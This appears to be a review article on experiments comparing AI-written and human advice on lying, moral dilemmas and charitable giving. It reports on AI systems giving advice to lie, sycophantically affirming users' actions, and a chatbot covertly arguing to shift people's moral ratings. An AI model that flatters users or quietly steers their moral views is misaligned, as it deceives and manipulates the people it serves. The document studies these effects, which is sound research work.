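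Another 793 participants read this advice. Their average reports ranged from 4.26 to 4.57 across the four groups, compared with 3.99 without advice, although the smallest increase was just short of statistical significance. Advice therefore increased lying even when nobody had told the advisors which behaviour to promote.

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, re-analysed the original data and confirmed the direction, size and statistical significance of the main results. The results also held under other reasonable methods of analysis. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the re-analysis did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

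### Norms, justifications and responsibility

After the task, participants rated how appropriate, how common and how justifiable it is to report a higher roll than the true one. Advice to lie raised all three ratings. The table shows the ratings, on scales from 0 to 100, for the groups that read AI advice without knowing its source and for the group that read no advice.

| Rating of over-reporting | No advice | AI advice to lie | AI advice to be honest |
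|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 24.7 | 33.7 | 21.9 |
| Common | 66.0 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| Justifiable | 29.4 | 41.4 | 28.7 |

Among participants who knew the source, human and AI advice changed these ratings to a similar extent. This is evidence against the idea that people learn about social norms only from other people, and against the idea that they find encouragement from a machine a weaker excuse than encouragement from a person.

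Participants also divided responsibility for their report between themselves and the advisor, on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the advisor's). Those who knew the advice came from an AI system averaged 28.3, and those who knew it came from a person averaged 27.0. Both groups kept most of the responsibility for themselves, and they assigned about as much to a language model as to a human stranger.

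Shifting responsibility to the advisor does not seem to explain who lied. Participants who assigned more responsibility to the advisor did not tend to report higher rolls, but those who considered over-reporting more common or more justifiable did. Advice to lie also did not reduce guilt overall. The average guilt rating was 11.2 after such advice and 8.2 without advice, a difference just short of statistical significance. However, more people had probably lied in the group advised to do so, so the advice may still have made them feel less guilty about each lie.

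Participants gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. The advice may have led people to lie by making lying seem more acceptable, or people may have lied first and adjusted their opinions afterwards. Leib and colleagues therefore drew no causal conclusion from the ratings.

### Why advice to be honest did nothing

Without advice, participants' average report exceeded the honest average by 0.49, so advice to be honest could have lowered it. But people who read such advice reported about as much as those who read none.

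One likely reason is that the researchers' instructions had already asked all participants, including those who received no advice, to report their roll accurately. Advice to be honest repeated this request, whereas advice to lie offered a new point of view. Running the experiment without the request could show whether advice to be honest works on its own.

Another possible reason is that people who are tempted to lie look for an excuse, which only advice to lie gives them. People who already intend to tell the truth do not need advice. The ratings fit this explanation, since people's views of lying were roughly the same with advice to be honest as with no advice.

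The advice may also have been unconvincing. Many of the honest texts warned of penalties or detection, and participants had good reason to disbelieve them. One AI text included the claim that "the computer can see everything", and a human text included a similar one, although participants rolled their dice in private. One human advisor asked for an honest report but added that there was no penalty for a false one. The coders had checked the advice for clarity but not for persuasiveness.

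Participants who read advice to be honest reported rolls similar to those of participants without advice, but they reported less guilt, averaging 4.1 compared with 8.2. The advice may have reassured people who gave up money to tell the truth, as Leib and colleagues had suggested such advice could.

A modest effect on conduct is also possible. Even with all four honesty groups combined, the data are compatible with a drop of about 0.24 in the average report, or half of its excess over 3.5.

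### The 2021 experiment with pairs

The team had already found much the same pattern with an older model and a different task. For *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues collected advice from 395 people and used it to train GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. They then recruited 1,572 participants for a die-roll task played in pairs.

In this task, the first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, rolled another die in private and reported a number. The players earned money only if their reports matched, from 50 cents each for two ones to three dollars each for two sixes. Only first players received advice.

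First players reported an average of 4.22 without advice, 4.99 after AI advice to lie and 4.22 after AI advice to be honest. These averages come from groups that did not know the source of the advice. Human advice had similar effects, and, again, disclosing the source made no significant difference. Participants guessed the source correctly 52.95% of the time, not significantly better than chance.

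The paired task makes it harder to tell why someone lied. A first player who falsely reports a 6 gains nothing unless the second player also reports a 6. The lie may therefore be selfish, an attempt to help the partner, or an invitation to cheat together. Participants in the later experiment acted alone, so advice to lie appealed more directly to self-interest.

The agreement between the two experiments makes it less likely that the main result arose by chance or depended on one model. It is weaker evidence than an independent replication, because the same researchers ran both experiments and used human advice to train the AI system each time.

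### What close matching leaves out

Matching the texts helped the researchers attribute any difference in conduct to the source of the advice rather than to poor grammar or vague wording. It also made the two sources more alike, because GPT-J learned how to advise from the human texts and human coders then removed anything incoherent or unclear. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written and human-written advice of similar quality had similar effects, but not that AI systems and people would give equally influential advice without this matching.

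The disclosure may have narrowed the gap further. Participants were told that the algorithm had learned from other participants' advice, so some may have treated the AI text as indirect human advice. People might react differently to a commercial chatbot they know by name.

Leib and colleagues separate the ethical risk into two steps, in which an AI system first gives corrupting advice and a person then follows it. Their experiment tests only the second step, because they trained GPT-J on advice to lie. A deployed assistant may have guardrails that make it refuse or recommend honesty, and this kind of experiment cannot measure how often it would do so.

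GPT-J is also far weaker than the models of 2026. It produced short, fixed texts that could not respond to a participant's doubts. Today's assistants can adapt an argument to the user and write much more than people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared live chats about a donation. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and human advisors wrote 64.5, but donations did not differ significantly.

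Leib and colleagues proposed extending their work by dropping the screening and seeing how people respond to whatever the model produces. They also proposed training a model over many rounds, with feedback on which advice people follow, to see how persuasive it can become. For a fair comparison, human advisors would then need the same feedback.

Researchers can also give people and the model the same instructions instead of training the model on human texts. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* used this method with GPT-4 and 51 human advisors. They advised people on whether to keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Another 633 people, the evaluators, could then spend up to 20 of their own points to reduce the earnings of those who had made the choice.

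Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing people who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent 4.3 points if the person had received advice to be selfish and 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from GPT-4 or a person did not affect the punishment, although evaluators held selfish people more responsible when they had followed AI advice. The evaluators knew what the advice recommended and who had written it, but they never read the text. The results therefore show how people judge those who receive advice, but not whether GPT-4 writes more persuasively than a person.

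Human and AI advice can differ a good deal when researchers do not match the texts. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that human advice was more specific and referred more to social norms, whereas AI advice guided readers through the reasoning and dealt more with risk and strategy. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reported that people cooperated more and gave away more money after human advice than after AI advice. Because both the wording and the source differed, either could have caused the gap.

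## Separating who gives the advice from what it says

A comparison between "AI advice" and "human advice" mixes at least three things: the words of the advice, the label that names its author, and the reader's guess about who wrote it. A chatbot may write longer or more cautious advice than a person. People may react differently to the same sentence if they think a machine wrote it. Without a label, some readers will guess the author from the style.

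The source effect is the change in conduct caused by who or what people believe gave the advice, with the content held fixed. The content effect is the change caused by what the advice says, whoever gave it. Matching the texts closely, as in the die-roll experiment with GPT-J, reduces the content effect but does not measure it.

### Crossing texts with labels

To measure both effects, a researcher can show AI-written and human-written advice under each of two labels, one naming an AI system as the author and one naming a person. This crossed design has four cells. The table gives invented results for an experiment in which participants read advice and then decide how much of $10 to donate.

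| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Human text | $4.50 | $5.00 |

The words stay the same within each row, so the 50-cent difference is the source effect. The $1.50 difference within each column is the content effect, because the label stays the same. A study that gave each text only its true label would compare $3.00 with $5.00. The $2.00 gap is the sum of the two effects, which can't be separated using those two cells alone.

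The effect of the source may also depend on the text. Suppose the human text raised only $3.00 under the AI label, perhaps because a personal appeal is less persuasive when readers think a machine wrote it. The source effect would then be 50 cents for the AI text and $2.00 for the human text. A researcher who used only AI text would find only the 50-cent effect and might wrongly conclude that the source hardly matters.

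| What the study compares | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI text under both labels | The source effect for AI text | Whether human text works differently |
| Both texts under the same label | The content effect under that label | Whether the label matters |
| Each text under its true label | The combined effect | How much is due to source and how much to content |
| Both texts without a label | The content effect, plus any effect of readers' guesses | What a label would change |

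### What readers guess without a label

Leaving out the label isolates the effect of the content only if readers cannot guess who wrote the text, or do not care. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) collected evidence on the quality of moral texts and on whether readers could identify their source. In a moral Turing test, judges try to distinguish a machine's answers about right and wrong from a person's. In a comparative version, they judge which answer is better.

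The 286 US adults in the final sample read ten pairs of short texts on whether an act was wrong, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one text in each pair. The other was the answer the researchers judged best among those from 68 philosophy students.

Participants first rated the texts without knowing that a machine had written some of them, and only seven suspected it. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, among other qualities, but no more compassionate. Since nearly everyone assumed that people had written both texts, participants preferred GPT-4's answers for their content.

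The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one text in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of participants chose correctly more than half the time. Many said that word choice and length had helped them. GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324 for the other texts.

Readers of the matched die-roll advice, by contrast, guessed its source no better than chance. An unlabelled comparison is therefore more likely to be free of source effects when the texts are alike and readers have no reason to suspect a machine. The moral Turing test is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a 2023 model and recorded people's opinions of the texts rather than their conduct.

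### When a label would be false

Two cells of the crossed design pair a text with the wrong author. Telling participants that a person wrote GPT-4's text, or that GPT-4 wrote a person's, deceives them, and many experimental economists rule out deception. Researchers can avoid it in a few ways, each with a drawback.

One way to avoid lying about who wrote the advice is to withhold the author's name and state the true odds that it was a person or an AI, as in the die-roll experiment. But then no group of participants firmly believes that the wrong author wrote it. Another way is to use a vague label such as "advisor". This may be literally defensible, but it still misleads readers who take it to mean a person when the advice came from an AI.

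A researcher can also reduce the advice to a recommendation that both a person and an AI system really gave, so that both source labels are true. DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026), in *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, registered a dictator game of this general kind with 1,200 participants. Either a person or an AI system advises some participants to keep $8 of $10 and others to split the money equally, and a control group receives no advice. However, such a short message leaves out the reasoning and tone in which human and AI advice usually differ.

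### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

The best-known test of source labels on moral advice used only AI-written text. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, although only the wording of the question had changed. The researchers kept three of each.

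They then recruited 1,851 US residents, who each read one answer and judged one version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Half the conditions attributed the answer to ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, and the other half attributed the same words to "a moral advisor".

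The advice changed judgments in both versions under both labels. In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used only the bridge version to test whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. They took one answer from each side and made a copy of each that kept the recommendation but dropped the reasons. The table shows the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

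| Experiment | Label | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, with reasons | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| 2023, with reasons | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2025, with reasons | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| 2025, with reasons | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| 2025, without reasons | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| 2025, without reasons | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 |

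The 2025 results come from 1,269 participants. They rated advice with reasons as more plausible, but under either label, the recommendation alone influenced them at least as strongly as the recommendation with reasons.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable, so they accept any answer they are given and justify it to themselves afterwards. Participants who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT, but rated ChatGPT as a weaker moral authority than the "moral advisor". The wording was identical, so the researchers think people exaggerated the argument's plausibility to make up for the adviser's lack of authority. The ratings fit this account but do not establish it, because participants gave them after making their judgments. Some participants may also have treated any recommendation as a hint about the answer the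 researchers wanted.

Krügel and colleagues concluded from both experiments that the label made almost no difference. The table suggests a more cautious reading, because the advice had a larger effect under the "moral advisor" label in all three comparisons. In 2023 the difference between labels narrowly missed statistical significance in the bridge version (p = 0.054) but was far from significant in the switch version (p = 0.62). In 2025 the researchers tested advice to push and advice not to push separately, and found no significant difference between labels for either.

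When both directions of advice in the 2025 data are combined, the effect is about 58 percentage points for the "moral advisor" and 48 for ChatGPT. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. These are rough calculations from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper. They suggest that the source of the advice has a modest effect and that its content has an effect about five times as large.

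Even that source effect may have little to do with whether the advice came from a person or a machine. "Moral advisor" suggests expertise as well as a human author, and an ordinary stranger might have had less influence. Neither experiment included advice written by people, so they also can't show whether people give more persuasive moral advice than ChatGPT.

Both analyses included only participants who could later identify their adviser and the advice. In the 2023 analysis, this left 767 people, 41% of those recruited. Dropping people after they have seen the label can undo the benefit of random assignment, since those who remember one label may differ from those who remember the other. It may also exaggerate the influence of advice in general, because it removes inattentive participants.

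Neither experiment included a group without advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included one in a study in Japan. Of the 111 people who answered without advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people were divided among four tasks, including both trolley problems, and read advice from GPT-4 that was attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert.

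Judgments in the switch version moved towards the advice under both labels. In the bridge version, where Krügel and colleagues had found their largest effects, Ikeda found no significant change. Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on decisions driven by negative emotion, but this does not explain the American results. The studies differed in their texts, language, participants and exclusion rules. Ikeda also found that ChatGPT and the expert had similar influence, so the studies conflict over how much advice influences people, whoever gives it.

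### Human advice in economic games

Babin and Chauhan let the wording of the advice differ along with its source. Their participants played three games for small sums: a public goods game, a dictator game and a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two players each earn 100 tokens if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. Refusing to cooperate guarantees 50 tokens.

Both kinds of advice made players more prosocial, but prosocial choices were more common after human advice. The published abstract reports a 14% higher probability of cooperating in the stag hunt, 19% higher contributions to the public good and 8% more giving in the dictator game.

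The human advice came from earlier players. The AI advice, printed in full in the appendix to Babin and Chauhan's 2024 version, often made no recommendation. For the dictator game, it listed being generous, being selfish and finding a middle ground as options, with the comment that "there is no right or wrong answer". For the stag hunt, the advice was to consider one's tolerance for risk, with a note that the safe choice might better suit people who dislike losses. Such advice gives a player less reason to cooperate than simply being told to by a previous player.

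The instructions in the appendix describe three ways of receiving advice, which allow different conclusions:

- Some players chose between human and chatbot advice. Those who chose a person may already have been more cooperative, so a difference in their behaviour need not be an effect of the advice.
- Some players could buy up to three pieces of advice from either source. The same problem arises, and the amount of advice can differ as well.
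- Some players received advice from a randomly chosen source without a label, and earned a small bonus for guessing the source correctly. Random assignment rules out self-selection here, but a difference could still come from the wording or from players' guesses.

The experiment did not show the same text under two labels, so it cannot isolate the source's effect on conduct. The gap is more likely due to content, because some advice was hedged and some was specific. A researcher could test this by asking the chatbot for a clear recommendation that appeals to fairness and showing it with and without the chatbot's name.

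The experiment does give direct evidence that the source of advice affects demand for it. Players preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it, and they made these choices before reading any of the advice. People may therefore seek human advice more often without being any more likely to follow it than the same advice from a machine.

### Punishing people who took advice

The source of advice could also affect how onlookers judge the person advised. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra predicted that evaluators would punish a selfish person less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, because a human can take more of the blame.

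The evaluators never read the advice, so its wording could not affect them and the design isolates the effect of its source. The researchers could describe that source truthfully because people had actually received advice from both sources.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of even half a point out of 20 between punishment after AI advice and after human advice. The difference was 0.02 points for selfish people who had followed selfish advice (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.30) and 0.18 for those who had ignored generous advice (−0.49 to 0.14). Punishment depended more on whether the advice had been selfish or generous than on whether it came from an AI or a human.

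Part of the content effect may be a penalty for ignoring advice, whatever its content. Evaluators also punished generous people slightly more if those people had ignored selfish advice. But the difference in punishment between following and ignoring advice was much larger for selfish people (1.8 points) than for generous people (0.5 points).

Evaluators held selfish people who had followed AI advice only about two points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, than those who had followed human advice. They may not have thought such a small difference was worth paying for. They could also punish only the person who had made the choice, which may have drawn their attention away from the adviser.

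### Why the findings disagree

These studies disagree about whether the source matters partly because they compare different things. When the content stays the same, as in the trolley and punishment experiments, changing the label has little effect. When each source writes its own advice, either can do better. Human advice did better in Babin and Chauhan's games, but Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that a chatbot steered people towards a particular investment fund more effectively than paid human advisers did. Such results depend on what each adviser wrote, and a new model or a different instruction could reverse them.

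A human labelled a "moral advisor" or an "expert" also sounds more authoritative than a chatbot, but an anonymous participant in an online study may not. An experiment that compares a chatbot with an expert may therefore find a source effect that would disappear if the human were an anonymous participant.

The source of advice may also affect some outcomes more than others. It influenced which advice players wanted to buy and, slightly, how evaluators divided responsibility, but it had little effect on punishment. A study of people's preferences and a study of their conduct can therefore both be correct even if they reach opposite conclusions about whether the source matters.

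### Rules that require AI to identify itself

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act now requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that users must learn this no later than their first interaction, and that the duty covers AI companions but not recommender systems.

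The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left this date unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes a grace period for older systems, which lasts until 2 December 2026 and covers only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format.

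One purpose of these rules is to reduce deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). Disclosure can prevent one kind of deception by telling people what they are talking to. It protects them from bad advice only to the extent that knowing the source makes them less likely to follow it, and the experiments suggest that this protection is weak. In the 2025 trolley experiment, the advice kept most of its influence when it was attributed to ChatGPT instead of a "moral advisor".

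People may not notice that they need protection from such advice. In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, yet the judgments they said they would have made still tended to follow the advice they had read. Krügel and colleagues concluded that people should always know when they are dealing with a bot, but that transparency is not enough.

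Telling people more about the adviser may not help much either. The slides for *AI Advice and Cooperation* report that a chatbot changed people's choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even when they knew which option it favoured. Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

Labelling who wrote a text could make people more careful without changing whom they trust. In an experiment summarised in Economist Writing Every Day's *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024), readers bought more fact-checks when a label named the author of a paragraph, but they did not trust human authors more than ChatGPT. Moral advice is harder to fact-check, because a recommendation to sacrifice one person to save five is not a factual claim.

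The content of the advice had a larger effect than its source, which suggests regulating or redesigning what chatbots recommend. Krügel and colleagues proposed that chatbots decline to take sides on moral questions, or give arguments for both sides. By the time of their second paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either option. They warned that a chatbot may still miss less obvious moral choices in everyday requests, and that a chatbot would be of little use if it declined every request involving such a choice.

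## Testing moral influence in live conversation

In most of the experiments described so far, participants read a short, fixed text. People who consult a chatbot about a moral choice, however, usually explain their situation, object to the reply and get another. To study influence in such conversations, researchers have to give up control over the wording, because the model writes each message in response to what the participant types.

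Researchers can still assign participants at random, but to a system rather than a text. The system consists of a model and a system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. Two participants in the same treatment may read quite different advice. The difference between treatments is the average effect of talking to one system instead of another, and it includes the effects of all differences between the conversations, such as length, tone and recommendations.

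*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) describes a group game in which each player had an AI assistant that encouraged them to contribute either more or less. The selfish assistant had the stronger effect, but this may be only because it recommended bigger changes. It suggested cutting a pledge by two or three tokens, whereas the cooperative assistant typically suggested adding one.

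Researchers also find it hard to tell which part of a conversation mattered. If people who read more arguments for their own view changed their minds less, the arguments may have been the cause, or people with firm views may have steered the chatbot towards those arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, addressed this by also sending their chatbot a set of standard opening messages and scoring its first replies, which no participant could have influenced.

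### How often chatbots take the user's side

Much of the research on live advice concerns sycophancy, an advisor's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or has done. Researchers can measure it in existing chatbots, or change the system prompt to use it as an experimental treatment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

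The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open-weight models. They used another language model to classify whether each reply explicitly affirmed the user's action. The table shows the share of affirming replies among those that took an explicit position.

| Prompts | Number | Humans affirming | Models affirming, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
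| Open-ended questions asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the survey as showing that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because they report the models' results as differences from the human rates of 39% and 0%. The 87% in the table depends on that reading, since it is the sum of the 39% human rate and their 48-point difference.

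The percentages exclude the many replies that took no explicit position. For the advice questions, this left the median model with only 885 replies. The percentages therefore describe what models do when they take a side, which may be less than half the time.

The Reddit posts come from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The human rate for these posts is 0% because the researchers kept only those where the community's verdict was yes. A second group of people would probably have disagreed with some of those verdicts and scored above 0% too. Cheng and colleagues checked their result against other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers, and report that it held.

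Maier and colleagues object more broadly to this comparison because the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm, and so may be harsher than what the same people would say in a private conversation. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit reflects the norms of a particular population.

Maier and colleagues could test the objection with their own data, because they had recorded people and ChatGPT-5.5 giving advice in private chats under similar instructions. Using an adapted version of Cheng and colleagues' classification prompt, they found that 87% of the AI advisors explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the user was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisors, so the model was still much more sycophantic than people outside Reddit. But the human advisors seldom challenged the user either (only about 3% did), and roughly half were neutral. The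 users were deciding how much to give to charity, which also gave advisors less to criticise than a typical Reddit post would.

### What an affirming chatbot does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether sycophancy changes how people see their own conduct. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people, preregistering each by recording their plans before collecting the data. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to advice that either affirmed or disapproved of the user's actions.

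In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. They read a single reply, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it.

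In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. A follow-up study used the same design with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The table shows the differences in ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who received affirming advice and people who received disapproving advice.

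| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, named source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but they were smallest in the live chat, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference in willingness to repair was −0.75 to −0.22. People may be harder to influence about a conflict they lived through than about one they have only read about. The live chat is the closest of the three to ordinary use, so its results are the best guide to what chatbots do outside the laboratory.

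Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on either rating. Participants trusted the advice more when they thought it came from a person, but it influenced them about equally under either label. This matches the trolley experiments, in which the content of the advice mattered much more than its source. An AI system had written all the replies, so Cheng and colleagues had to deceive half the participants in the second experiment about who wrote them in order to keep the text the same under both labels.

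None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot or a group that received no advice, so the gap between the groups could mean that affirmation made people less willing to apologise, that disapproval made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot for comparison. They had a model draft replies without instructions to take sides, then used a second call to the model to remove any remaining validating language. In a study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This does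 not contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding on willingness to apologise, which is a different outcome, but it makes it more plausible that some of their effect came from the disapproving chatbot.

### Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,510 US adults. Each participant completed ten of 30 decision tasks, most of them for real money, including a dictator game and a public goods game. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending a substantial amount or sending little or nothing. They then decided without a chat, after chatting with a standard chatbot, or after chatting with one that was also prompted to help them feel confident in their leaning.

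The researchers measured the gap between the average final choice of people who had leaned one way and that of people who had leaned the other. If sycophancy entrenches people, talking to the chatbot should widen that gap.

| Treatment | Chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap compared with no chat, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 62% | −0.22 |
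| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.03 (not significant) |

The standard chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap between the two sides' views. The effect in moral tasks did not differ significantly from that in other tasks. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. It most likely narrowed because even a flattering chatbot's replies include points the user had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, participants were also more accurate after the standard chat.

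This result can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues'. In both studies, people who talked to the more affirming of two chatbots stayed closer to their original view. Conlon and Schwardmann add that an ordinary chatbot can be sycophantic and still make people's choices more moderate than they would be without a chatbot. It is unclear whether this holds when people are defending their own past behaviour, because the 30 tasks were mostly standard economic decisions in which participants had no reputation or relationship to protect.

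### Dividing £97 after a conversation

In a study by Maier and colleagues, each participant entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. They decided after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, after a live chat with another participant, or without advice.

| Treatment | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
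| Chat with ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Chat with a person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper's title says that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The average donation was £4.6 lower after a chat with ChatGPT-5.5 than without advice. A rough calculation from the published test statistic gives a 95% confidence interval from about £10 lower to £1 higher. The data are therefore compatible both with no effect and with the AI conversation cutting donations by a third.

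The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The comparison between ChatGPT-5.5 and no advice gave a factor of 2.37 in favour of no difference. Someone who started out thinking an effect and no effect equally likely should then be only about 70% confident that there was no effect. The evidence that AI and human advice led to similar donations is stronger, with a Bayes factor of 5.21.

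Another weakness of the comparison with the no-advice group is that participants in the two chat groups stated a provisional donation before their conversation, while the no-advice group made only a final decision. People who have named an amount may feel committed to it, which could hide some of the advisor's influence. The provisional amounts did predict the final ones very closely. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by asking everyone for an initial leaning, including people who had no chat.

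The human baseline also fell short of what the researchers had intended, because only 64% of those who chatted with a person believed that they had done so, even though the researchers had truthfully told everyone that there was no deception. Everyone who chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 believed that it was an AI system. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at pairs in which the person receiving advice believed it came from a human. But, as in the trolley experiments, leaving people out after random assignment weakens the comparison.

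### Why the model gave everything alone and about £37 in conversation

Maier and colleagues also put the donation decision to the model outside any conversation with a participant. In 20 out of 20 attempts it gave the full £97 to charity, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an advisor. In the live chats, it suggested an average of £36.7 when it named an amount, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisors suggested.

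The human advisors and the model probably arrived at similar figures for different reasons. The advisors came from the same pool as the people they advised, so they had similar views about how much to give. The researchers think the model reached a similar figure by accommodating the user. A user who opens by proposing to donate £30 gives the model a starting point it did not have when it answered alone.

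The explanation fits the high rate of affirmation, but the experiment did not test it directly. A researcher could test it by having simulated users open with randomly chosen amounts and measuring how closely the model's suggestions follow those amounts. The averages also leave out the 36% of AI conversations and 67% of human conversations in which the advisor never named an amount.

Asking a model what it would do is much cheaper than recruiting people to talk to it, but its answer can differ from the advice it gives them. A researcher who had only asked ChatGPT-5.5 for its own decision would have wrongly predicted that it would urge users to give everything away.

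Despite this result, conversations with AI can change donations. The system prompt told ChatGPT-5.5 to discuss the decision and stay on topic, but gave it no goal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give to Save the Children. The 2,888 participants could each donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI conversation raised donations by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence. The researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later and could no longer detect either effect.

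The stakes also differed, and people may give away a few pence more easily than a share of £97. But the most obvious difference is the instruction to persuade. Maier and colleagues' experiment provides evidence about an ordinary advisor that goes along with the user, but little about a system set up to raise money.

### Moral ratings that seemed to shift for two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of deliberate persuasion on moral judgments. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

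After rating each case, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven people rated all the cases once more about two weeks later.

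The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5.

| Cases | Participants | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

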